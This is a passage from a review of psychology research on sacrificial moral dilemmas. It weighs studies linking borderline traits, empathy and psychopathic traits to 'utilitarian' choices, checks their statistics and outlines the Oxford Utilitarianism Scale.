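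The split is useful because it separates having many borderline traits from being a psychiatric patient.

All the women answered the layoff and transplant stories in all three roles, plus a new story called "early departure". In it, Julie has to leave her flat two weeks before she can move into the next one. She leaves a friend a voicemail saying she is coming to stay, and arrives that evening. The friend's roommates are taking their final exams and don't get along with Julie. The respondent plays the friend, Julie or one of the roommates, and decides whether Julie stays. Turning her away is the group-oriented decision.

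The table shows how many women in each group made the group-oriented decision.

| Story and role | Patients (15) | High-trait controls (13) | Low-trait controls (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff: boss | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Layoff: spokesperson | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Layoff: one of the five | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Early departure: friend | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Early departure: Julie | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Early departure: roommate | 4 | 4 | 2 |
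| Transplant: surgeon | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Transplant: new patient | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Transplant: one of the five | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All decisions | 57 of 135 (42%) | 52 of 117 (44%) | 50 of 135 (37%) |

The three groups did not differ reliably in any story or role. Nasello had predicted that the patients would make fewer group-oriented decisions. They made slightly more than the low-trait controls, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

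The roles again had large effects. Taking the role of the one lowered the share of group-oriented decisions from 86% to 53% in the layoff story, but raised it from 12% to 53% in the new early departure story. More than half of the women who imagined being Julie would rather find somewhere else to stay than disturb the roommates, but few of those who imagined being the friend would send her away.

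Nasello and Triffaux built the story around the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who have gone along with a small request find it harder to refuse a larger one. In the story, the friend never says no to the voicemail, and Julie then turns up at the door. A simpler explanation may be enough, since most people find it hard to turn away a friend in need and many hate to impose. Either way, putting respondents in the position of the one person does not always make them favour themselves.

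The women also filled in a questionnaire about how they usually make decisions. Patients reported weighing up alternatives less than either control group did, and putting decisions off more than the low-trait controls. According to the dual-process model, people who deliberate less should sacrifice the one person less often. But none of the decision styles significantly predicted group-oriented decisions, so there was no support for this second way that borderline traits might lead to refusal either.

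### Why 43 women cannot rule out a small effect

Nasello and Triffaux calculated that 41 participants would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.55. That looks optimistic. For a single trait and a yes-or-no choice, a standard formula for the number of people needed is

n ≈ 7.84 / [p(1 − p) × (ln OR)²]

where p is the share of people who make the choice and OR is the odds ratio per standard deviation of the trait. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold. With an even split and an odds ratio of 1.55, the formula gives about 163 people. Each woman answered every story in three roles, but even if those counted as answers from three different people, the study would have needed about 54 women. In the transplant story, where only 15% of answers were group-oriented, the required number roughly doubles.

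The effects from the 2023 study are also smaller than 1.55. Patients scored about 84 points higher than low-trait controls on the inventory. If the 2023 layoff coefficient held across that whole gap, and 53% of low-trait controls gave up their job as the spokesperson, about 38% of patients would be expected to do the same. In groups of 15, that means five or six patients compared with eight controls. Seven patients actually gave it up. Researchers would need about 150 women in each group to detect that difference reliably.

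In the patient study, the confidence intervals for the effect of each additional point of borderline traits run from 0.985 to 1.172 in the layoff story and from 0.987 to 1.017 in the transplant story. Both intervals include 1, so the study didn't reproduce the 2023 effects. They also include the 2023 estimates, so it doesn't contradict them.

The transplant story is also a weak test of this hypothesis because 91% of surgeons already refuse to kill the new patient, which leaves little room for people with borderline traits to refuse more often. A story that divides people more evenly would make the predicted effect easier to detect.

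The patient study does not seem to have appeared in a journal since Nasello defended his thesis in November 2023, but its raw data are public, so other researchers could combine them with data from new patients.

### Is affective empathy higher to begin with?

Nasello and Triffaux also found no significant difference in affective empathy between the groups, which is a second problem for the hypothesis. Patients averaged 45.9 on the Basic Empathy Scale, high-trait controls 45.5 and low-trait controls 41.9. The four-point gap between patients and low-trait controls is about half a standard deviation and is in the expected direction, so a larger study might well confirm it. Because this study did not establish that patients have more affective empathy, testing whether they choose differently could not tell us much about the dual-process model.

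Other research supports the premise only partly. *Cognitive Empathy Differences on the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy* (Axiaq, MacIntyre and colleagues, 2025) describes emotional empathy in borderline patients as "typical or heightened" and cognitive empathy as reduced. The review *Empathy, Mentalization, and Theory of Mind in Borderline Personality Disorder* describes a study in which patients also did worse than controls on cognitive empathy but scored higher on affective empathy. The abstract of a 2015 brain-imaging study of 82 people without a diagnosis, included in Neuroscience News' *People with Borderline Personality Traits May Be Less Empathetic*, notes evidence of both heightened and reduced empathy.

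Whether patients appear to have difficulty reading other people's feelings may depend on how researchers measure it. In *Effects of intranasal oxytocin administration on empathy and approach motivation in women*, patients did worse than controls on a test of cognitive empathy, and the difference accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. Nasello's patients, who filled in a questionnaire, rated their cognitive empathy as highly as the controls did. A questionnaire measures how well people think they understand others, which can differ from how well they do.

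It is also unclear whether the affective scores capture compassion for other people or distress at their suffering. The same review reports a brain-imaging study in which patients doing an emotional empathy task showed more activity than controls in an area associated with personal distress. Compassion for the man on the footbridge is a reason not to push him, but someone who simply finds the whole scene unbearable has no clear reason to prefer either option, because people die in both.

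### More distress, but no fewer sacrifices

Evidence from Italy fits this distinction. In *The Role of Trait Empathy in Moral Decision Making*, Alfeo, Zappimpulso and Lanciano (2025) gave footbridge-type dilemmas to 78 people without a diagnosis and measured their borderline traits, empathy, response times and emotions afterwards. Participants with more borderline traits reported a stronger general tendency towards personal distress and stronger negative emotions after choosing. But neither borderline traits overall nor empathy predicted who refused the sacrifice or how quickly people answered.

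Participants with more borderline traits felt worse, as the hypothesis assumed, but they chose much as everyone else did. The researchers recorded these emotions after the choice, so the choice may have caused them. People may also expect to feel terrible whichever option they pick, which would give them no reason to refuse.

One component of borderline traits did predict choices. People with more emotional lability (moods that change quickly and easily) refused the sacrifice less often. This is the opposite of the Liège prediction, even though lability seemed the component most likely to produce refusals. I would give this result little weight, because testing several components makes a chance finding more likely. A sample of 78 can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more, so the absence of an overall effect is about as inconclusive as in Liège.

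*Le scelte morali nel disturbo borderline di personalità* (Dula, 2024), a master's thesis from Padua, compared 11 residents of a psychiatric facility with 41 healthy controls. The patients scored higher on empathic concern (20.1 vs. 16.8) and personal distress (13.5 vs. 8.8), but the two groups scored the same on perspective-taking. Yet the patients accepted the sacrifice more often in four of the seven dilemmas in the basic set. In the footbridge dilemma, 45% of patients and 15% of controls found the push acceptable.

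All 11 patients had personality disorders, but only six had a borderline diagnosis, so borderline traits may explain little of the result. The patients also more often accepted some harms that the outcome couldn't justify, including one in a second version of a lifeboat story (36% compared with 7%), which concern for saving more lives can't explain. Dula then used process dissociation, which combines answers to both kinds of dilemma to estimate concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately, and found no significant difference between patients and controls on either. Her thesis is mainly useful as an example of a group that had higher empathy scores and also accepted more sacrifices.

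### Are the choices "egocentric"?

To explain the opposite results of 2023, Nasello and colleagues concluded that people with more borderline traits may make "subtle egocentric choices". A spokesperson who keeps his job and a dying patient who chooses the lethal operation on the newcomer both favour themselves. The researchers call the tendency subtle because nobody in the stories can find out who decided, and because the patient's choice also saves four other people.

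If this is right, borderline traits should have opposite effects within each story. Spokespersons with more borderline traits should favour the group less often, while employees among the five should favour it more often. In the transplant story, new patients should sacrifice themselves less often and dying patients should choose the operation more often. Borderline traits shouldn't affect the choices of the boss or the surgeon. A model with one odds ratio per story cannot detect this pattern.

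The available clues don't favour the egocentric reading. Borderline traits did not significantly predict whether new patients sacrificed themselves. Egocentric respondents should be rare among those who did, yet this group's median borderline score was 115, slightly above the overall average of 110. Among the employees, 94% already favoured the group, so their answers provide little evidence either way.

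The patient study allows a more direct check, because its published counts show how often the women in each group favoured themselves. Across the three stories, each woman answered six times as somebody with a personal stake. Patients chose the option that served their own interests in 48 of 90 cases (53%), high-trait controls in 39 of 78 (50%) and low-trait controls in 47 of 90 (52%). When answering as Julie, eight of the 15 patients gave up the place to stay, compared with six of the 15 low-trait controls. There is no sign of a difference between the groups, though the numbers are too small to rule out a slight one.

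Nasello and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Saunders and others, which reported that people with borderline personality disorder failed to sustain reciprocal cooperation. Selfishness is not the only possible explanation, since people who expect a partner to let them down may withdraw to protect themselves.

Research on how patients judge other people's character makes this plausible. Healthy adults usually hold a bad opinion of someone less firmly than a good one, so they can revise it when the person behaves better. In *Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2020), patients were more certain than healthy participants of their beliefs about people who had behaved harmfully, and slower to change those beliefs. Patients treated in a therapeutic community were more open to revising them. In bargaining experiments, patients have also judged fair offers to be less fair than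 controls did, and have rejected them more often, against their own interests.

Distrust can't directly explain the 2023 results either, because the spokesperson and the dying patient decide alone and only once, and nobody can cheat or repay them. Another possible explanation is that losing a job frightens people more if they are already anxious or short of money, and the 2023 model included neither anxiety nor income. Nasello and colleagues suggest that people with more borderline traits may be more sensitive to how much is at stake.

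"Egocentric" is a strong word for such a small difference. One standard deviation more in borderline traits would raise the share of spokespersons who keep their own job from 46% to about 51%, while switching from the boss's role to the spokesperson's raised the share who protected the spokesperson's job from 8% to 46%. Nasello and colleagues also ask why five coworkers' jobs should count for more than one's own.

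## Do more empathic people refuse to sacrifice the one?

On average, people with more affective empathy approve of the sacrifice slightly less and choose it slightly less often. Nasello and Triffaux (2023) found this in *The role of empathy in trolley problems and variants*, which pooled earlier studies. The link comes mostly from stories like the footbridge case, and in a few stories it is reversed.

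### Thirty-four papers

Nasello and Triffaux searched four databases for papers published before the end of July 2022 and kept 34, which cover about 26,000 people from the general population and 383 from special groups such as patients. Most of the researchers measured empathy with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Several had confused judging an act with choosing it, so Nasello and Triffaux reclassified those studies and calculated separate averages for judgements and choices.

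| Type of empathy and answer | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective, judging the sacrifice | 27 | −0.198 | −0.230 to −0.167 | about 4% |
| Affective, choosing the sacrifice | 12 | −0.151 | −0.244 to −0.057 | about 2% |
| Cognitive, judging the sacrifice | 9 | −0.141 | −0.243 to −0.039 | about 2% |
| Cognitive, choosing the sacrifice | 9 | −0.07 | −0.154 to 0.009 | about 0.5% |

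For affective empathy, the confidence intervals for judging and choosing overlap almost entirely, so there is no good evidence that it matters more for one than the other.

Results vary much more from study to study for choices than for judgements. All 27 correlations between affective empathy and judgement were negative, and their spread suggests that a new study of the same kind would find a correlation between −0.33 and −0.06. For choices, the same calculation gives a range from about −0.5 to +0.2, so a new study that asks people what they would do could easily find no link or a weak positive one. The link was stronger in older samples, which explains part of this variation.

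The 27 judgement studies are also less independent than they look. They come from at most 18 papers, and one team ran ten studies for a single paper.

### Pushing a man and throwing a switch

Under the dual-process model, empathy should matter most when the act itself is upsetting to imagine. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave the switch and footbridge cases to 1,339 volunteers. In the footbridge case, the 16% who accepted the push averaged 20.5 on the empathic concern scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, compared with 24.4 for everyone else. In the switch case, people who accepted the sacrifice averaged 23.6 and people who refused it averaged 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups did not differ reliably on the index's other three scales in either case.

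The published size of the footbridge gap, 0.51 standard deviations, is too low. The published means and standard deviations give about 0.69. The lower figure matches the result of a shortcut formula that assumes equal-sized groups, but 213 people accepted the push and 1,111 did not.

Gleichgerrcht and Young repeated the experiment with other stories. In one, people hiding from enemy soldiers can smother a crying baby to avoid discovery. In another, someone can divert toxic fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one. They also used the transplant case.

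In July 2026, Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, published two experiments with 1,135 and 927 Japanese adults. They added stories in which the respondent is one of the five people in danger:

- **Department store:** turning on the ventilation saves the five but sends toxic smoke to a person on another floor.
- **Cemetery:** the respondent has to stab a hiker to stop a clan from killing the five.
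- **Spaceship:** power is running out, and the respondent can cut off one person's hibernation unit.
- **Lifeboat:** the respondent can push an unconscious passenger overboard to keep the boat afloat.

In the spaceship and lifeboat stories, the one person will die whatever the respondent does.

For each sacrifice, the table shows how much higher people who refused scored on empathic concern than people who accepted. The figures for Gleichgerrcht and Young account for unequal group sizes.

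| Story | Study | Accepted the sacrifice | Gap in empathic concern (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Gleichgerrcht and Young | 62% | 0.10 |
| Toxic fumes | Gleichgerrcht and Young | 62% | 0.09 |
| Footbridge | Gleichgerrcht and Young | 16% | 0.69 |
| Crying baby | Gleichgerrcht and Young | 16% | 0.63 |
| Transplant | Gleichgerrcht and Young | 17% | 0.85 |
| Switch | Nonami and colleagues | 51% | 0.08 |
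| Footbridge | Nonami and colleagues | 21% | 0.25 |
| Department store | Nonami and colleagues | 63% and 65% | −0.04 and 0.12 |
| Cemetery | Nonami and colleagues | 33% and 47% | 0.24 and 0.26 |
| Spaceship | Nonami and colleagues | 60% | 0.30 |
| Lifeboat | Nonami and colleagues | 50% | 0.23 |

Both studies find the contrast between the footbridge and the switch, but the footbridge gap is much smaller in Japan, corresponding to a correlation of about −0.10, compared with −0.25 for Gleichgerrcht and Young. If the link is equally strong all along the scale, the Japanese figures imply that about 21% of people with average concern would approve of the push, compared with about 25% of people one standard deviation lower. The figures from Gleichgerrcht and Young imply 14% and 24%. On both estimates, most people with below-average concern would still refuse.

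People were more willing to accept the sacrifice when they were among the five, but the link between empathic concern and refusing it was no weaker. Similarly, in the Liège transplant story, respondents who played one of the dying patients chose the operation less often if they had more affective empathy (a correlation of −0.16).

The spaceship story doesn't fit the pattern, because it produced the largest gap even though Nonami and colleagues classed it as indirect harm, like the switch. They suggest that respondents saw the sleeper as a fellow crew member rather than a stranger. It may also matter that cutting off someone's life support targets that person, even without physical contact, whereas the switch and the ventilation redirect an existing danger. The researchers used only one story of this type, so their data can't separate these explanations.

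### Is it high concern or low concern that matters?

Gleichgerrcht and Young also grouped people by their answers to both trolley stories. People who accepted both sacrifices averaged 20.5 on empathic concern, people who refused both averaged 24.2, and the majority, who would throw the switch but not push the man, averaged 24.7. The people who refused both were therefore no more compassionate than the majority. Nonami and colleagues found the same pattern in Japan, with averages of 3.07, 3.25 and 3.26 for the same three groups on a five-point scale.

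People with unusually little concern for others more often accept pushing someone, but people who refuse even to throw the switch don't have unusually high concern. They may refuse because they follow a rule against killing or don't want to get involved. A questionnaire about compassion wouldn't measure either reason.

Low concern could also make people more willing to do wrong in general. To check this, Gleichgerrcht and Young asked 513 people whether they would report personal expenses as business expenses to save on tax. About 62% said yes, and their empathic concern was not reliably lower than that of the people who said no. This is weak evidence against the idea, because tax fraud has no visible victim to feel sorry for. A better test would be a story in which the respondent hurts a particular person for money.

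### People who have trouble naming their feelings

Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, studied alexithymia, a trait that often comes with low empathy. People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions. They might know that they are upset, but not whether they are angry or sad. Patil and Silani reasoned that people use their own feelings to make sense of other people's, so someone with alexithymia should feel less for the man on the footbridge.

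In this study, 331 Italian speakers rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was to push the man and to divert toxic fumes. The average rating was 2.5 for the push and 4.6 for the fumes. With each additional point of empathic concern, the odds of a higher rating for the push were 6.5% lower, or about 23% lower per standard deviation. Empathic concern made no reliable difference to ratings for the fumes. As predicted, people with more alexithymia rated the push as more appropriate and had less empathic concern.

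However, low concern explains very little of the link between alexithymia and approval. One standard deviation more alexithymia raises approval of the push by only about 0.015 standard deviations through reduced concern, or about a tenth of the total link on a rough conversion. The paper's abstract overstates the role of reduced concern by attributing the whole increase to it. Patil and Silani also measured everything in one survey, so their data don't establish the causation implied by "leads to" in the title.

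The later paper *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016) argued that autistic and alexithymic traits should push people in opposite directions. Autistic people tend to feel more personal distress in demanding social situations, which would make them refuse the sacrifice, while alexithymia reduces concern for others and makes the sacrifice easier. Personal distress predicted refusal in only two of the studies of choices that Nasello and Triffaux reviewed. Both had fewer than 40 participants, and one of the samples consisted of autistic adults.

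### Understanding feelings without sharing them

The average correlation between cognitive empathy and judgement is −0.141, but it weakens to −0.097 when one outlying study is removed. Nasello and Triffaux add that the link tends to disappear when researchers take other traits into account, and conclude that cognitive empathy has only a trivial role.

In an addendum to his thesis, Nasello sees this as a problem for the dual-process model. He reasons that cognitive empathy is a cognitive process, so people with more of it should make more group-oriented decisions, but the pooled data show a weak link in the opposite direction.

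I don't think the dual-process model predicts this, because a person can be good at reading faces without comparing the outcomes. Patil and Silani, who also worked from that model, expected perspective-taking to make no difference, and they found none. Measuring working memory or a preference for careful reasoning would be a fairer test of the model.

### Concern for whom?

Empathy questionnaires measure how people feel about others in general, but a trolley problem puts six particular people in danger. The American psychologist Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis gives a reason to ask which of them the respondent feels for. It holds that when we feel concern for somebody in need, we want to help that person for their own sake, rather than to relieve our own discomfort. To tell these motives apart, Batson and his colleagues varied how easily participants could walk away from someone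 who was suffering. People who only want relief should leave when leaving is easy, while people who are concerned should stay and help.

On Batson's account, concern for the five workers is a reason to push, whereas the emotional reaction in the dual-process model favours only the man on the bridge. The two accounts make the same prediction if respondents feel mostly for the man, but different predictions if they feel mostly for the five.

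In *Turning off the empathy switch*, Takamatsu (2018) asked 170 people online about six dilemmas. After each choice, they rated their empathy for the victim and for the people who would be saved. People who felt strongly for one side usually felt strongly for the other (r = 0.86). Those with more empathy for the victim tended to choose the sacrifice less often (r = −0.22), while empathy for the saved had no reliable correlation with the choice. Nasello and Triffaux mistakenly attribute the −0.22 to empathy for the saved.

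When Takamatsu put both ratings into one model of the footbridge case, each extra point of empathy for the victim was associated with about 17% lower odds of greater willingness to push, and each extra point for the people saved with about 15% higher odds. The pattern was the same in a lifeboat story where the sacrifice would also save the respondent. Across all six dilemmas, the published correlations imply that empathy for the victim alone accounts for about 5% of the variation in choices, and the two ratings together for about 9%. The difference between people's empathy for the two sides therefore predicts their choices better than their total empathy does. General empathic concern, measured by questionnaire, had no reliable link with choices in this sample (−0.14, p = .069).

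This supports Batson's account, but participants rated their empathy only after choosing. Those who had decided to push the man off the bridge may have preferred to report feeling little for him.

Takamatsu's first study, with 275 people, shows that compassion can be linked to opposite choices when researchers don't separate feelings for the victim from feelings for the people saved. Participants rated how compassionate and how sad they felt. Those who felt more compassion were less willing to push someone in the footbridge case but more willing to sacrifice someone in the lifeboat story. (The paper's discussion section reverses these directions.) Takamatsu acknowledges that participants may have been thinking of the victim, the people saved or both. In the lifeboat story, they may well have felt for everyone on board.

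Nasello and Triffaux also describe a study by Rosas and colleagues (2019) that included dilemmas in which the greater good didn't require killing anyone. In one story, a person could give up some comfort to donate money to starving people. In another, a firefighter had time to save either his mother or a successful peace negotiator. People with more empathic concern were more likely to think it wrong not to donate and wrong not to save the negotiator. More empathic people can therefore favour the greater good in such cases.

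### When the respondent's own job is at stake

In the Liège layoff story, people with more affective empathy made more group-oriented decisions. Nasello and colleagues estimated that the odds of such a decision rose by a factor of 1.038 with each additional point on the affective scale, or about 1.31 with each standard deviation. The link appeared when respondents played the spokesperson (correlation 0.15). In that role, 54% gave up their job, and one standard deviation more affective empathy would raise that share to about 60%.

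Batson's hypothesis easily explains this. In the footbridge case, empathy for the victim competes with empathy for the five. In the layoff story, the only people a spokesperson can feel for, apart from himself, are his five colleagues, so all of his empathy favors the group.

The result refutes the simpler idea that empathic people always favour the one over the group, but it doesn't refute the dual-process model. A spokesperson who keeps his job harms five people for his own benefit, so a reaction against harming others would also lead him to give up the job. To test the two accounts against each other, researchers would need a story in which respondents have to harm somebody directly to help people they care about more.

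The late student in the earlier tram study was in a similar position to the spokesperson, but the results were more mixed. Nasello and colleagues found that low affective empathy was associated with fewer group-oriented decisions among men and more among women. When men played the driver, those with more affective empathy stopped for the student more often. This makes sense because the driver can see one person standing on the platform, while the harm to the passengers is spread over many people and may never happen.

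Wanting to look good may also motivate the spokesperson's choice. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) point out that many studies have linked empathic concern with altruistic behaviour, but that most did not vary reputation separately. Some people who seem altruistic may care what others think of them. The colleagues in the layoff story never find out who decided, but the researchers see the answers. People who describe themselves as empathic on a questionnaire may want to give answers that match that description.

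### Experiments that raise empathy

Nearly all the evidence so far is correlational. Experimenters can't assign people a personality, but they can try to raise empathy in a randomly chosen group. Only two of the 34 papers in the meta-analysis included such an experiment.

Conway and Gawronski (2013) showed some participants an upsetting picture, such as one of a crying baby, with each dilemma. These participants were more averse to causing harm but no less concerned about outcomes. Côté, Piff and Willer (2013) asked people to take the perspective of someone who would lose out when money was divided. Nasello and Triffaux describe this experiment inconsistently. They first count it as evidence that empathy affects choices, then write that the instruction had no significant effect. Both could be true if the instruction affected only some participants.

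Patil and Silani list further experiments that gave participants more reason to care about the victim. People became less willing to sacrifice someone when researchers emphasised the person's humanity or competence, or drew attention to their age. A drug that raises serotonin levels also made people less willing to cause harm, especially those with high empathy. Gleichgerrcht and Young describe an experiment in which participants who had just watched a funny video accepted the footbridge push more often, perhaps because a cheerful mood reduced their concern.

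These experiments make it more plausible that empathy affects answers, but most of them change other things too. Telling people that the victim is a child, for example, may increase their compassion, but a child also has more years of life to lose, which even someone who felt no compassion might count as a reason to spare him. A funny video may make the exercise seem less serious. To attribute the change in answers to empathy, researchers have to measure how much empathy each group feels and check that it explains the difference between the groups' answers.

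Every experiment that added personal details gave them about the potential victim. On Batson's account, giving the five workers names, faces and families should make people more willing to push. If emotion matters only as a reaction to the act, those details should make little difference. Randomly assigning participants to read personal details about the victim, the five or neither would test this directly, without relying on feelings that people report after choosing.

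### Is empathy a reliable guide?

The neuroscientist Jean Decety argues in *Why Empathy Is Not a Reliable Source of Information in Moral Decision Making* (2021) that empathy can mislead people. We empathise more easily with friends and members of our own group than with strangers, and more easily with one identifiable person than with a large group. The strength of our empathy is therefore a poor guide to how many people need help or how badly they need it. The primatologist Frans de Waal, by contrast, regards empathy and reciprocity as the two pillars of human morality.

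Nasello and Triffaux side with Decety because their correlations are small. I don't find this convincing. If empathy for the victim and empathy for the five favor opposite choices, as they did for Takamatsu's participants, a general empathy score will correlate only weakly with the final choice, however strongly people feel. We also can't judge from a small correlation whether empathy is reliable. To show that it misleads people, researchers need a case where people broadly agree on the right answer.

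Batson's own work offers better evidence for Decety. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), he and his colleagues had participants distribute benefits among several people. Participants led to feel empathy for one person were more likely to favour that person, even though they agreed this was less fair. In one experiment, participants could move a seriously ill child up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

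Defenders of empathy can reply that participants' empathy was too narrowly focused in this experiment because they had heard in detail about one child and almost nothing about the others. Considering everyone affected, as the veil-of-ignorance exercise makes people do, could correct this. People with more empathic concern also tend to score higher on impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

Decety is right that empathy can't settle how to divide help between people, because its strength depends on who has our attention. But people with less empathy don't necessarily judge better. Someone may accept pushing a man off the footbridge because he has thought carefully about the five workers, or because he doesn't much care what happens to the man.

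## Why do callous people often give the "utilitarian" answer?

People with strong psychopathic traits (callousness, manipulativeness and impulsive antisocial behavior) choose the group-oriented option somewhat more often than other people. The dual-process model predicts this, because a callous person has little emotional reaction to overcome, so even a mild interest in saving the five can decide the answer.

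The best-known evidence comes from *The mismeasure of morals*, in which Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 14 dilemmas to 208 undergraduates. The students also filled in questionnaires on psychopathy ("I like to see fist-fights"), Machiavellianism (a cynical and manipulative attitude towards other people) and how meaningless they found life. Willingness to make the sacrifice correlated at 0.38 with psychopathy, 0.35 with Machiavellianism and 0.21 with finding life meaningless. The first two correlations hardly changed when the researchers controlled for gender and the wish to look good.

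Bartels and Pizarro argued against psychologists who treated refusing the sacrifice as an error. By that standard, the people who make the fewest moral errors would tend to be cold and manipulative. They objected that researchers can't use the dilemmas to distinguish careful reasoning from indifference to the victim. They acknowledged that the link with callousness doesn't show utilitarianism is false, because a theory's truth doesn't depend on the character of its supporters.

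Self-interest may be a further motive. In nine of the 14 stories, the respondent will also die unless they sacrifice somebody. For example, a submarine captain can shoot an injured sailor so that the oxygen lasts for him and the rest of the crew. The published correlations between psychopathy and the utilitarian answer average 0.27 across these nine stories and 0.15 across the other five. For Machiavellianism, the averages are 0.27 and 0.09.

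Part of the gap for psychopathy probably has another cause. Three of the other five stories involve throwing a switch, which upsets people less. The footbridge and transplant cases alone average 0.21 for psychopathy but only 0.05 for Machiavellianism. Manipulative people may therefore be more willing to kill mainly when it also saves their own lives, as it would for the dying patients in the Liège transplant story.

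### A small link on average

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled 17 results in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* and found an average correlation of 0.16 between psychopathic traits and favouring the sacrifice. This is less than half the correlation found among the undergraduates and accounts for under 3% of the variation in answers. It is about as strong as the link with affective empathy, which runs in the opposite direction. The results also vary with the questionnaire and stories used.

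| What the researchers used | Results pooled | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | 4 | 0.30 |
| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | 8 | 0.06 |
| Personal and impersonal dilemmas combined | 7 | 0.26 |
| Impersonal dilemmas only | 7 | 0.09 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 11 | 0.06 |

The last two rows fit poorly with the dual-process model, which implies that callousness should matter most in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case. The combined sets may give a higher figure because averaging over more stories measures a person's tendency more precisely. Marshall and colleagues warn that they had too few studies to make such comparisons firmly.

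Published studies may also exaggerate the link. The main analysis included 27 samples, some of which were given tests of moral reasoning instead of dilemmas. Across all of them, the link averaged 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

### Do callous people judge differently or only choose differently?

Cima and colleagues (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did. If such people know right from wrong but ignore that knowledge when they decide, psychopathic traits should be linked to utilitarian answers when researchers ask what people would do, but not when they ask what is acceptable.

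Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether they would make the sacrifice in each of ten dilemmas and whether it was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits more often said they would make the sacrifice (p = .048), but they were no more likely to call it acceptable (p = .945). The link with choice came from the items on callousness and manipulation. For each standard deviation increase in scores on those items, the odds of choosing the sacrifice rose by about 24%.

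The contrast between choice and judgement is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Tassy and colleagues tested each question separately and report no test of whether the two links differ. The coefficients for callousness and manipulation are 0.40 for choice and 0.09 for judgement, and their margins of error overlap widely. The sample also included only 11 men.

In *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, Bacchini, De Angelis and colleagues asked 755 Italian adolescents whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable. Those with more callous and unemotional traits more often said the footbridge push was acceptable. Callous people therefore probably differ from others in what they find acceptable, as well as in what they say they would do.

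### Harming one person and caring about everyone

People can accept a sacrifice without sharing a utilitarian's equal concern for everyone. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that an egoist, who thinks only his own good matters, also rejects many conventional moral rules.

In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who accept sacrifices care more about the general good in other situations. In their first study, 194 Americans judged four personal dilemmas and six cases of misconduct at work, such as an underpaid executive padding his expense account. Someone devoted to the general good should be fairly strict about such conduct, but people who accepted more sacrifices were more lenient about it (r = 0.25). They also had more psychopathic traits (r = 0.29). When the researchers put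 psychopathy and empathic concern into one model, only psychopathy predicted how wrong people thought the sacrifices were.

A utilitarian might also break a rule about expenses if that did more good, so Kahane and colleagues went on to test more direct signs of impartial concern, such as how much of an unexpected bonus people would give to a charity in the developing world. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that, in these studies, people who accepted more sacrifices were no more willing to give money to the distant poor, to treat foreigners and compatriots alike, or to identify with humanity as a whole. On some measures, they were less willing.

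The meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues may contain an error. In the first study, psychopathy correlated at 0.29 with accepting the sacrifice and at −0.32 with rating it as wrong. For the fourth study in the same paper, Marshall and colleagues list a correlation of −0.33, by far the most negative among the dilemma studies. They may have used wrongness ratings for that study without reversing the sign. If so, correcting the sign would raise their average from 0.16 to about 0.20, which is still small.

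In *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022), Cacace, Simons-Rudolph and Dubljević asked 825 American students what mattered to them when they decided whether something was moral. The questionnaire included no dilemmas about sacrificing people. Students with more psychopathic traits gave slightly less weight to whether people ended up happy or suffering. The link was very weak (standardised coefficient of −0.10), but it is the opposite of what one would expect if callous people were utilitarians.

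### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane's group developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two sides of utilitarianism separately. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

- **Instrumental harm** (four statements) is the willingness to harm some people for the benefit of more. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* gives the wording. One statement accepts torturing an innocent person if this would help prevent a bomb from killing hundreds, and another accepts a short period of political oppression for the sake of general well-being.
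- **Impartial beneficence** (five statements) is equal concern for everyone, even at great cost to oneself. One statement holds that a person must give up a leg if this is the only way to save somebody else's life in an emergency.

*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* notes that researchers can add the scale's two parts together or analyse them separately. Adding them can give very different people the same score. A ruthless person who averages 6 on the four instrumental harm items and 2 on the five impartial beneficence items gets a total of 34 (4 × 6 + 5 × 2), and so does a self-denying person who averages 1 and 6 (4 × 1 + 5 × 6).

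These two people differ in empathic concern. In the studies that the Liège meta-analysis on empathy reviewed, empathic concern correlated positively with impartial beneficence (0.33 to 0.38) and negatively with instrumental harm (−0.16 to −0.20). *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that people who donate a kidney to a stranger, an example of impartial beneficence, have more empathic concern than other people and are better at recognising fear in faces, whereas people with psychopathic traits have less concern and are worse at recognising fear.

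### Process dissociation step by step

Ordinary dilemmas can't show whether people who sacrifice one to save five care about the five or are indifferent to the one, because the harm always saves more people. Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, adds dilemmas in which the harm outweighs the benefit.

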